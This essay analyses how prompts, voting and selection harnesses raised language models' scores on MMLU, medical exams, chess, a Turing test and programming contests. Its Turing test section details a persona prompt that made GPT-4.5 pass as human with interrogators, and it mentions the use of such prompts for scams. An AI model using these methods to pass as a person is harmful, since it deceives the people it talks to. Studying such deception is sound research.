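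In December 2023, Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini* (2023) that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% on MMLU and was the first to exceed the expert threshold. Under the usual test conditions, with five solved examples and a direct answer, Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. The team got the 90.04% by sampling 32 chains of thought per question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, the team used that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. It chose the required level of agreement on separate validation questions.

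Suppose at least 60% of the chains must agree. If 24 of the 32 chains lead to option B, the program submits B. If the most popular option gets only 13 votes, the program discards the chains and submits the direct answer.

The Gemini report's appendix shows how much this rule raised the score. Ultra scored 84.0% with its single most likely answer, 85.0% with a simple majority of the 32 chains, and 90.0% when the agreement rule chose between the two. At least one of the two methods must therefore have been right on at least 90% of the questions, so they must often have failed on different ones, and the level of agreement must have been a good guide to which to trust. Google's earlier work on Flan-PaLM also suggests that agreement is a good guide to accuracy. When the model skipped the 45% of MedQA questions on which its sampled answers agreed least, it got 82.5% of the rest right.

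The Gemini Team also tried the 32-chain method on GPT-4, which scored 87.29%, less than a point above its standard score. Microsoft replied the same month that GPT-4 could reach about 90.1% with Medprompt-style prompts.

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought with the agreement rule | 90.04% | 87.29% |
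| Microsoft's engineered prompts | Not tested | About 90.1% |
| Expert estimate, for comparison | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The leading model changes from row to row, and a method that one company developed on its own model helped the other company's model much less. Google's result came with a new model, but GPT-4 had been available since March, so only GPT-4 reached human level well after its release. There is more than one candidate date for when it did.

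The margins in the two record claims are very small. Gemini Ultra beat the expert estimate by 0.24 points, or about 34 questions. A score near 90% could easily change by that much on another set of 14,000 questions of the same kind. GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by fewer than 15 questions. The expert estimate rests partly on guesses and is too imprecise for a ranking this fine, so it is safer to say that both models matched it.

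Both results were also expensive to produce. At 32 chains per question, one pass through MMLU requires about 450,000 answers. An independent evaluation, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), did not sample repeatedly because of the cost, and noted that doing so may not be feasible in many situations. Most people who used these models in late 2023 would have seen results closer to the first row of the table than to the second or third.

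### Exams and medical practice

Unlike a patient, a multiple-choice question supplies the right answer along with a few wrong ones. Nori, King and colleagues found an example of how much that helps. About one in seven of the official practice questions referred to an image, such as a photograph or a graph, and their version of GPT-4 could only read text. It still got 70% of these questions right on one official set and 80% on the other. One question describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years and refers to a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 used his history to choose the most common cause of acid reflux, which was correct. This is sensible reasoning that students also use, but it means that a high score does not show that the model could have interpreted the photograph.

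Nori, King and colleagues did not score GPT-4 on the 13 computer simulations in Step 3 of the USMLE, in which the candidate manages a patient's care as the case develops. Nori, Lee and colleagues did not test Medprompt on open-ended questions, and they warned that its results do not show that it would work in health care.

Google's work suggests that exam scores can be a poor guide to the quality of open-ended answers. Flan-PaLM had cleared the pass mark on MedQA, but clinicians judged only 61.9% of its long answers to patients' questions to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. Med-PaLM, with its 40 extra examples, also reached 92.9%, although its exam score was no better than Flan-PaLM's. However, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate material, compared with 1.4% of the clinicians' answers.

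Med-PaLM 2 did better. Physicians compared its answers with other physicians' on 1,066 consumer questions and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria, but the physicians' answers did better on avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant content. Singhal and colleagues point out that the physicians who wrote the competing answers had no specific clinical situation to work from, and that the model's answers were longer, which may have helped it. In a smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters for the model and 337.5 for the physicians.

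### Questions in the training data

A model that has seen test questions in training may have memorized the answers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so Nori, King and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by prompting the model to reproduce test questions and measuring how closely its output matched the originals. GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, almost word for word 17% of the time. Its output never reached a 50% match on the official licensing material.

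A match is good evidence that a question was in the training data, but questions without a match may have been there too. GPT-4's higher score on the official material, which was behind a paywall, than on MedQA, which is public, is better evidence against contamination. If leaked questions had been responsible for much of GPT-4's success, one would expect it to score higher on MedQA.

Singhal and colleagues at Google could search the text used to train PaLM 2 directly. They counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared there. Only 0.9% of MedQA questions overlapped, but the share ranged from 21% to 48% for the six medical and biological subjects in MMLU. Med-PaLM 2 tended to score slightly higher on overlapping questions, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the nine question sets, MedMCQA, where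 it was 4.6 points. They did not check whether the correct answers also appeared, so their results may understate the benefit of training on them.

Leaked material can have large effects. The Gemini Team fine-tuned Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages that matched the training set of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ultra then scored 96.0%, compared with the 87.8% reported without those pages, though the two tests also used different numbers of solved examples. The team removed the test questions they could find from Gemini's training data but still warned that leaks may affect results on public tests.

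Any leak of test questions into GPT-4's training data would affect its scores more than the measured gain from prompting. GPT-4 had the same weights with a plain prompt as with Medprompt, so whatever it had memorized was available both times. Longer reasoning might help a model recall a question it has seen, but that would be unlikely to produce similar gains in medicine, law and engineering.

### Faulty questions

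Some test questions have a wrong answer in the key or more than one defensible answer. One of MMLU's college medicine questions is about the main factors determining success in sport, and its options include "a good coach and the motivation to succeed" and "innate ability and the capacity to respond to the training stimulus". A coach and a physiologist might well choose differently, and one of them would be marked wrong.

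PubMedQA shows how such questions affect a comparison with people. Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors of strong models on it to noise in the answer key, and note that the human rater scored only 78.0%. So a model that scores 82% may be better at the task, or it may have picked up the habits of the people who wrote the key.

Faulty questions are unlikely to explain Medprompt's gain on MedQA, because GPT-4 was graded against the same answer key with and without Medprompt. They matter more on MMLU, where the claims rest on beating a fixed estimate of expert performance by a fraction of a point. If 1% of the MMLU answer key were wrong, about 140 questions would be affected, four times the margin by which Gemini Ultra beat the expert estimate.

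## Chess notation and persona prompts: abilities found by rewording the input

In the two cases here, people changed only the text that went into the model, whereas Medprompt relied on thousands of solved questions and several runs per answer. In September 2023, users gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a chess game in standard notation to continue, and it played at about 1,750 to 1,800 Elo, better than most people who play chess online. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, told GPT-4.5 to write like a shy 19-year-old who uses slang. People who chatted with both the model and a real person picked the model as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona.

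### A chess game as a text to continue

Chess players record their games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A header names the players and their ratings, and numbered moves follow. In "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, and White brings a knight to f3.

A language model predicts how a text continues, so if the text stops after "1. e4 e5 2.", the most likely next text is a move by White. Ordinary software plays that move, adds the opponent's reply to the text and runs the model again. The prompt doesn't list where the pieces stand, so the model has to work out the position from the moves each time.

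OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on September 18, 2023. That evening Grant Slatton (2023) posted on X that it played chess at around 1,800 Elo. It easily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level he rated at 1,700 and lost respectably at 2,000. His earlier chess bot, which used GPT-4 with long prompts, board descriptions and written-out reasoning, had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

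Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the new model to Lichess, a free chess site. He wrote a header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. He played a few dozen games in positions that had never occurred online, and the model still played well enough to beat him, a casual player.

### How strong the play was

Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the most thorough of the early tests, cost him about $100 in OpenAI fees. In his 439 main games, the instruct model played Stockfish weakened to between about 1,300 and 2,000 Elo.

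The instruct model scored 142 points in the 439 games, counting one point for a win and half for a draw, which is 32%. In the Elo system, a 32% score implies a rating about 130 points below the opposition. The model's opponents averaged about 1,830, so its rating is 1,696. This counts every illegal move as a loss. Excluding games that ended in an illegal move, the score is 38% and the rating 1,743.

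The rating also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Over all games, the rating was 1,742 at temperature zero and 1,519 at 0.8. Acher estimated the rating at 1,750, give or take 50, and warned that Stockfish's ratings at reduced strength are also estimates.

He put a rating of 1,750 in the top 15% of blitz (fast chess) players on Lichess. He had first guessed the top 30%, because he compared Lichess ratings directly with those of the international chess federation, which run lower. Lichess players chose to play chess, so the model would beat a larger share of the general public, but it was still far from master level. Dedicated chess programs had beaten the best humans long before, but it was new for a general language model to play a decent game.

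### Illegal moves

Slatton saw no illegal moves, and Carlini saw none in several thousand moves, but 70 of the 439 games (16%) in Acher's test ended with one. Most of the disagreement comes from how illegal moves are counted. Only 0.3% of the 23,066 moves in Acher's test were illegal, and in 53 of the 70 games the illegal output was all or the beginning of "1-0", which is how PGN records a win for White.

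The model nearly always had Black when this happened. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish and found a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in another 25, so a person playing Black might well have resigned. Other failures were formatting errors, such as promoting a pawn without naming the new piece or starting a comment where a move belonged. Moves that actually broke the rules, such as moving a piece that was shielding its own king, occurred in about 1.4% of the games.

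The other three OpenAI models did much worse against Stockfish. Like the instruct model, text-davinci-003 continues a given text, while the other two take chat messages. Acher instructed the chat models to play as a top grandmaster and then sent the moves as messages.

| Model | Input | Games | Games with an illegal move | Elo over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text to continue | 439 | 16% | 1,696 |
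| GPT-4 | Chat messages | 94 | 32% | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat messages | 30 | 93% | Not rated |
| text-davinci-003 | Text to continue | 52 | 98% | Not rated |

GPT-4's illegal moves were almost all real errors about the board, so software could not have repaired them as it could a missing promotion.

### Skill or memory

Published games cover the openings thoroughly, so a model could play the first ten moves from memory. Acher tested for this by starting 73 games with ten random moves, which produce positions that hardly anyone has ever played. Only two of those games contained an illegal move. The random moves usually left one side far ahead, so he could not estimate a rating from these games. He also played the model against a program that picks its moves at random. Of the 45 games without illegal output, the model won 44 and drew one.

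However, the model's play depends on earlier moves in the game. Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A strong player would respond by developing pieces sensibly, but the model brought out its own king, probably because people who play the Bongcloud online are joking and their opponents often join in.

Carlini then gave the model tactical puzzles from real Lichess games, once with the actual moves and once with an absurd sequence of legal moves leading to the same position. Its success rate roughly halved with the absurd sequence. The absurd moves may make it more likely that the players are weak, so the model continues with weaker moves. They may also make it harder for the model to keep track of the board. He did not settle which explanation is right, but under either one the model is predicting a plausible game, and it plays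 good moves because most published games are good.

Changing the names in the header had no such effect. Acher replaced a fictional world championship game by Carlsen with a tournament in Rennes between lower-rated players, and the model's rating went from 1,742 to 1,752. More direct instructions to play chess worked less well than the game record alone.

### Why chat models played worse

The puzzle came up again a year later. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far ahead of all the others. Every model got the same request, which Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes: act as a grandmaster, use standard notation and choose the next move. A forum post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, lists the four explanations that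 Dynomight proposed:

- large models learn chess from their first training, and tuning them to follow instructions destroys the skill;
- the instruct model saw more chess games in training;
- something about the design of particular networks matters;
- different kinds of training data compete with each other.

The training data surely matter. Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI paper from December 2023 that describes GPT-4's pretraining data as including chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1,800 or higher. He thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. OpenAI has not published a similar description of the data for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though it seems likely that the model was trained on a similar collection. But GPT-4 was trained on those games and still played at a rating of about 1,300, so the two models must differ in some other way.

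Acher blamed the tuning for chat and called his results the first solid evidence that it makes these models worse at a well-defined problem. The comparison is too weak to show this, because the models may also differ in training data and many other ways. Instruction tuning in general can't be the cause either, because OpenAI had also tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions. Slatton called it a "pure completion model", which describes how it takes input but not how OpenAI trained it.

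Dynomight's follow-up a week later is better evidence, because it changed the prompt but not the model. Willison reports that giving the model three examples of a game with a valid next move greatly improved its play. Asking it to repeat all the previous moves before adding its own also helped, and the two together brought GPT-4o, a chat model, close to the instruct model. Repeating the moves makes the model's output resemble a PGN file, the kind of text it saw in training. Since prompting alone recovered the skill, chat tuning had not erased it.

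So the chat models probably kept much of the skill, and the chat format made it hard to bring out. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that researchers could not use Carlini's notation prompt on GPT-4, because the method needs an interface that simply continues a text and OpenAI offered its latest models only through chat.

The prompt also mattered for the older chat model. Acher got only two legal games out of 30 from gpt-3.5-turbo, but an early forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, put ChatGPT at around 1,000 Elo with the right prompt, at a time when videos of its absurd moves were popular. A later note in the post says that it understated the ability, since the instruct model played at 1,800 to 2,000 Elo.

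A suitable format is not enough by itself. text-davinci-003 also continues plain text, but 72 of its 73 games, including 21 against the random program, ended with an illegal move after about a dozen moves.

### Chess results from 2025 and 2026

Many later models played chess poorly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models in a conversational setup that let them ask for a list of legal moves, but only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat a player who moves at random. OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 758 on its low-effort setting. Scores varied widely with the conversation format and the prompt, as they had in 2023.

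In *Game Arena* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the chess ranking at 1,325, ahead of o3 at 1,009 and GPT-5.2 at 933. Those ratings come from games between the models and are not linked to human ratings, so they cannot be compared with 1,750. An analysis with Stockfish showed that the models differ little in the opening. They differ mostly in the middlegame and endgame, where they can no longer rely on memorized moves.

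### The Turing test and the persona prompt

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. In earlier three-party tests, people correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen found in 2024 that people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but in an easier version with only one conversation partner.

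The participants in the 2025 study were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and, in a repeat of the experiment, 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator chatted on a split screen with two witnesses, one human and one AI system, for up to five minutes and then chose which one they thought was human. The software delayed the AI system's messages to imitate reading and typing. Over eight rounds, most participants served four times as interrogator and four times as the human witness. The two experiments produced 1,023 games, typically with eight messages each.

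Four AI systems took part. GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B played both with and without the persona prompt. GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as weak opponents to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
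| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The human baseline is 50%, because in every game one witness wins and the other loses. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above it in both studies. Llama with the persona scored above it on Prolific, but was not significantly different from it among the undergraduates. One interrogator mistook the AI for the human with 87% confidence, and wrote that the actual human had "human imitation vibes".

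Without the persona, both models scored clearly below 50% with the undergraduates. On Prolific their results were not significantly below 50%, but each model played only 70 to 76 games, about half as many as with the persona. That is too few to reliably detect a deficit of several percentage points.

Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and recent news. The persona version also told it to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, didn't try very hard to convince anyone, and didn't pretend to have broad knowledge. It was told to leave out apostrophes and periods at the ends of sentences, use some slang, and mostly keep replies under five words. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after testing five prompts and seven models on their public website.

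The persona prompt suited what interrogators looked for. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned the witness's writing style. Not knowing something that any AI system would know was among the more reliable signs of a real person, and the prompt also gave the model that trait. Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

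### Reaching a skill and supplying a behavior

In both cases, a different prompt let an existing model outperform people it had not matched before, but the two prompts contributed very different things. A PGN header and a list of moves contain no advice about chess, and someone who cannot play could write them. Text-davinci-003 could not finish a game when Acher gave it the same kind of prompt. The instruct model's skill must therefore have come from its training, and the notation only elicited it.

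The persona prompt contains part of what the interrogators were judging, because its writers had learned from trials how a convincing witness behaves and put that in the prompt. On this view, the rise from 36% to 73% came from a good style guide and GPT-4.5's known ability to follow one, not from a hidden ability.

Jones and Bergen call the division between the model's contribution and the prompt writers' "a distinction without a difference". They argue that ELIZA's programmers also deserve credit for its occasional wins, and that a developer could fine-tune a language model to behave the same way without a prompt. In their view, a model can pass largely because it takes on new characters easily. They also answer the objection that leaving out apostrophes is just a trick. Each verdict compares the model directly with a real person, so the model has to seem more human than that person, which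 style alone could not achieve, though poor style could make it lose.

The comparison with ELIZA is a weaker argument than the paper suggests, since nobody credits ELIZA with a hidden talent for conversation. The paper's other points are stronger. A few lines about a teenager cannot cover everything an interrogator might ask, so the model had to produce a fitting reply each time. GPT-4.5 also scored much higher than Llama with the same persona, so the prompt alone did not determine the result. However, the chess tests included a weak model with the good prompt, text-davinci-003, and the Turing test study has no equivalent. GPT-4o played only without the persona, so the gap between its 21% and GPT-4.5's 73% could come from the model, the prompt or both.

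The more of the scored quality a prompt contains, the weaker a higher score is as evidence of what the model learned in training. Chess notation contains very little of that quality, and a persona prompt contains some. Which cases count as hidden ability depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what people could do with a released model, for instance whether it could pose as a person in a scam, should count both. Backdating assumes that a skill dates from the model's training, and the case for that is much stronger with chess.

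The abilities also went unused for different lengths of time. Users found the instruct model's chess ability on the day of its release. GPT-4o had been available for about six months when Dynomight found a prompt that brought out most of the same skill, and Llama 3.1 had been available for about eight months when it matched the human witnesses.

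## Competitive programming from o1-ioi to o3

In 2022 and 2023, people raised models' scores by prompting them to write out their steps and by taking a vote over several answers. Reasoning models write long chains of thought unprompted, so these methods may help them less. Programming contests are a well-documented test of this. In 2024 OpenAI entered a reasoning model, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, with an elaborate procedure for choosing which answers to submit. It scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. By February 2025, OpenAI's next model, o3, had scored 395.64 on the same problems without that procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

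One interpretation is that the model learned in training to do what the hand-built methods did. Another is that it learned only the simpler ones, and that extra attempts, memory and tools still raise a model's score.

### The contests and their ratings

A contest problem describes a task in words, gives a few public examples with answers, and limits how much time and memory a solution may use. Contestants write programs, which the contest's software runs on hidden inputs. A program that runs too slowly fails even if its answers are correct.

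The website Codeforces holds programming contests and rates the contestants. Its ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess, so a contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead about ten times in eleven. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data. Each model could submit up to ten programs per problem.

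Hand-built selection methods were common in competitive programming before reasoning models. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode and its successor, AlphaCode 2, sampled up to a million programs per problem and then used a hand-built procedure to pick ten. AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% on average in contests with more than 5,000 participants, according to *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026). AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile.

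Reinforcement learning brought large gains without such a procedure. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, had a Codeforces rating of 808. The early reasoning model o1-preview reached 1,258, and o1 reached 1,673, better than 89% of competitors.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, so the two models have different weights. But OpenAI tested o1-ioi with and without the selection procedure, which isolates the procedure's effect.

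The IOI divides each problem into subtasks, such as a version with small inputs, and awards points for each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on every subtask. OpenAI's procedure worked as follows:

1. A program made a separate version of the problem for each subtask, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate solutions to each version.
2. The model wrote generators that produce random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The procedure kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
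3. Software ran every candidate on these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. Each candidate received a score from a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing public examples or the model's own tests.
5. The procedure submitted the best candidate from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down.

Clustering is a form of voting. Correct programs usually agree on every input, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. The score of a cluster was

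cluster score = average score of its programs − penalty × submissions already made from it

Suppose cluster A averages 0.80, cluster B averages 0.70, and the penalty is 0.15. The first submission comes from A. If it fails, A's score drops to 0.65 and the next submission comes from B. The penalty stops the procedure from using all 50 submissions on one common mistake. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating submissions to past IOI problems.

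When a submission solved a subtask, the procedure used that program to check candidates for any harder subtask that included all the solved subtask's inputs. It rejected candidates that gave different outputs on those inputs.

This contains a lot of human knowledge about how the IOI awards points, though no instructions for solving the problems.

### What the procedure added

The table gives the Codeforces ratings from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

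| System | How it chose submissions | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | No added selection | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi | Rejected programs that failed the public examples | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi | Full procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 | Learned ranking of about 1,160 programs per problem | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The full procedure added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating without changing its weights. The simple filter added 285 of them, and clustering, model-written tests and scoring together added the other 122. Anyone could have applied the filter, since it only involves running a program on the examples printed in the problem. The model could already run code while it reasoned, yet it evidently still produced many final programs that failed those examples.

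At the IOI, the system worked on the six problems for ten hours, with the same limit on submissions as human contestants. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so choosing which submissions to make added 57 points.

OpenAI also calculated that the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure could not reliably find them. This result does not count as crossing the gold-medal baseline, because no human contestant gets 10,000 attempts.

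### What o3 did instead

OpenAI tested o3 on the 2024 IOI problems after the contest. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each full problem, without splitting it into subtasks, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. This selection rule needs no clusters or scoring function. o3 scored 395.64 points, 183 more than o1-ioi had scored in the live contest. OpenAI confirmed that the contest took place after the model's training data ended, and searched that data for the problems.

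During its chain of thought, o3 often carried out some of the steps that people had designed for o1-ioi. It ran its programs on the public examples and revised them when they failed. When an answer was hard to verify, it often also wrote a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and is too slow to submit but easy to get right. It then compared the two programs' answers on small random inputs. In one example in the paper, o3 tests both programs on short random strings and prints any mismatch.

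OpenAI concludes that these strategies emerged from reinforcement learning and made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. The IOI result is good evidence that o3 did not need the procedure to win gold, but weaker evidence that the procedure would not have helped, since OpenAI did not report a test of o3 with it. Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to self-checking, because o3 also received much more training than o1.

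The Codeforces result depended on more help from outside the model than the IOI result did. A learned scoring function ranked the 1,162 programs that o3 wrote for each problem, and the ten submissions came from the top of the ranking. Based on the counts of correct programs in the paper's appendix, submitting one random program per problem would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems, and submitting ten would have solved about 62. With the ranking, o3 solved 73.

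On one hard problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, whereas the scoring function ranked a correct program first. The function is learned rather than designed by hand, but selecting among many answers still happens outside the model's own reasoning.

Contestants score more for solving problems quickly, but a model can work on all of them at once. To compare o3 with people, OpenAI therefore gave it the median score of those who had solved each problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants, but the best contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with 72% for o3.

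### Medical questions with o1-preview

Reasoning models also outperformed Medprompt, Microsoft's prompting procedure for GPT-4. In *From Medprompt to o1*, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI tested o1-preview on the same question sets with a plain prompt and no solved examples.

| Question set | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
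| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

On MedQA, o1-preview got about 51 questions wrong, compared with about 125 for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. It also cost less to run. The Japanese exam took place after the model's training data ends, so the model is unlikely to have memorized it. The researchers used 275 of its questions, in Japanese. Candidates usually need about 80% to pass.

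They then added Medprompt's techniques to o1-preview and ran each test three times. Including five solved examples significantly lowered its MedQA score and had a neutral or negative effect on average across all the question sets. A prompt written for medical questions helped slightly. Voting over several runs with shuffled answer options improved the score on every question set, as it had for GPT-4.

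Another pair of prompts changed how long o1-preview reasoned. One described an emergency and asked for an answer as fast as possible, and the other asked the model to take all the time it needed. Scores tended to be higher with the second prompt, which made the model reason for longer. Plain instructions could therefore still improve its results, but they did so by increasing test-time compute.

Each gain in accuracy on MedQA raised the cost about tenfold. GPT-4o with a few solved examples answered 88% of the 1,273 questions correctly for about $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with five votes reached 96% for about $500. Some of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, so 96% may be close to the highest score a model can reasonably get. If so, MedQA is no longer a very useful test of whether prompting helps the best models.

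### Controlled tests of prompting

Researchers often report a new prompting technique with their own choice of models, wording and marking rules, which makes gains hard to compare. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), a study from IBM, held these constant. It tested eight techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, about 4,300 in all. Eight model configurations answered without built-in reasoning, and four configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered with it. The study collected one answer per question for each combination of technique and configuration.

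| Prompt | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 48.27% | 70.84% |
| Think step by step | 52.68% | 70.69% |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | 52.52% | 70.33% |
| Make a plan, then answer | 52.88% | 70.32% |
| Write similar questions first | 52.96% | 70.46% |
| Write a background document first | 47.17% | 67.89% |

Without built-in reasoning, every prompt that asked for reasoning raised the score by about four to five points, and the differences among these prompts were not statistically significant. With built-in reasoning, none of the techniques measurably improved the score. Writing a background document lowered the score by 2.95 points.

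The two columns come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure the value of built-in reasoning. Preet and colleagues measured it by running the same model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit eightfold added only 0.48 to 2.10 points, partly because the models used 7% to 20% of the higher limit.

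They also found a marking problem that changed scores more than any prompt did. In the "similar questions" technique, the model answers its own practice questions before the real one. If the marking software reads the first answer instead of the last, the technique's score changes by more than 30 points. A careless comparison could therefore mistake a marking error for an effect of the prompt.

Their study covers only multiple-choice questions and did not adapt the prompts to each model. It also left out methods that sample several answers and choose among them, the ones that still helped o1-preview.

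Results for writing code are less uniform. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five prompts on 218 Python functions, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. GPT-4o gained less from elaborate prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some prompts made it worse. Qwen2.5, a small model from Alibaba, still benefited substantially from solved examples, including a prompt that paired correct reasoning with deliberately wrong reasoning. Results for Mistral's models were mixed, though its newer model was also far larger than the older one. None of the six is a reasoning model, so the benefit of elaborate prompts had begun to shrink in the GPT models before built-in reasoning arrived.

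A prompt can also help one model and harm a later one. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) told models to solve grade-school math problems using only the numbers and relationships given, with no common sense. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice. The strict rules prevented this error and raised its score from 93% to 97%, though on only 100 problems. On 1,317 problems, a model labeled GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the rules and 96.36% without them. Khan ran each problem once, and it is unclear which model he tested because its label is dated ten months before GPT-5's release.

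Telling a model to act as an expert does little to improve its accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas gave no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered scores, since an instruction to be an expert adds no knowledge of the subject. The persona helped in the Turing test because interrogators were judging how the model wrote.

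Prompting still matters more in open-ended work than on multiple-choice questions. Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes* reports two experiments with about 37,000 prompts. In some cases, changes in how people wrote their prompts accounted for nearly half of the improvement they got from a newer model, although the share varied greatly with the task. Prompts make so little difference on multiple-choice questions probably in part because the question already contains everything the model needs to know about what the user wants.

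### Which gains moved into the weights

The evidence fits the second reading better than the first, though the second needs one change. Models now largely learn in training the techniques that work within a single answer, such as writing out steps and checking a program before submitting it. In IBM's tests, step-by-step prompts gave reasoning models no measurable improvement, and o3 did not use the model-written tests that o1-ioi used. It is less certain whether this also applies to solved examples. They hurt o1-preview's performance on medical questions, but the other evidence comes from models without built-in reasoning.

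Methods that compare several answers have kept more of their value. Voting helped o1-preview, and ranking helped o3 on Codeforces. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) applied a hand-built clustering method, GenCluster, to OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b without changing its weights. Under the IOI's 50-submission limit, the model's score on the 2025 problems rose from 332.27 with 50 sampled programs to 446.75 with 5,000 per subtask, enough for a gold medal. GenCluster is much like the method that o3 had supposedly made unnecessary eight months earlier.

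A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can learn to check its work within one chain of thought, but it cannot compare that chain with 5,000 others unless some software collects them. Tools are a mixed case because training taught o3 when to run code and what to test, but someone still had to connect it to a computer that could run the code.

Harnesses can still help, as they did with 2026 reasoning models on ARC-AGI-3. *Solvita* (2026) reports Codeforces ratings of 2,700 to 2,850 for three models on their own and at least 3,000 for the same models inside a harness. The test covered 76 problems from 12 contests, with the same time limits as for people. These ratings need some caution because newer models could have seen the problems. *Solvita* describes the contests as later than the models' training data, but Codeforces held rounds with those contest numbers between June and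 August 2024.

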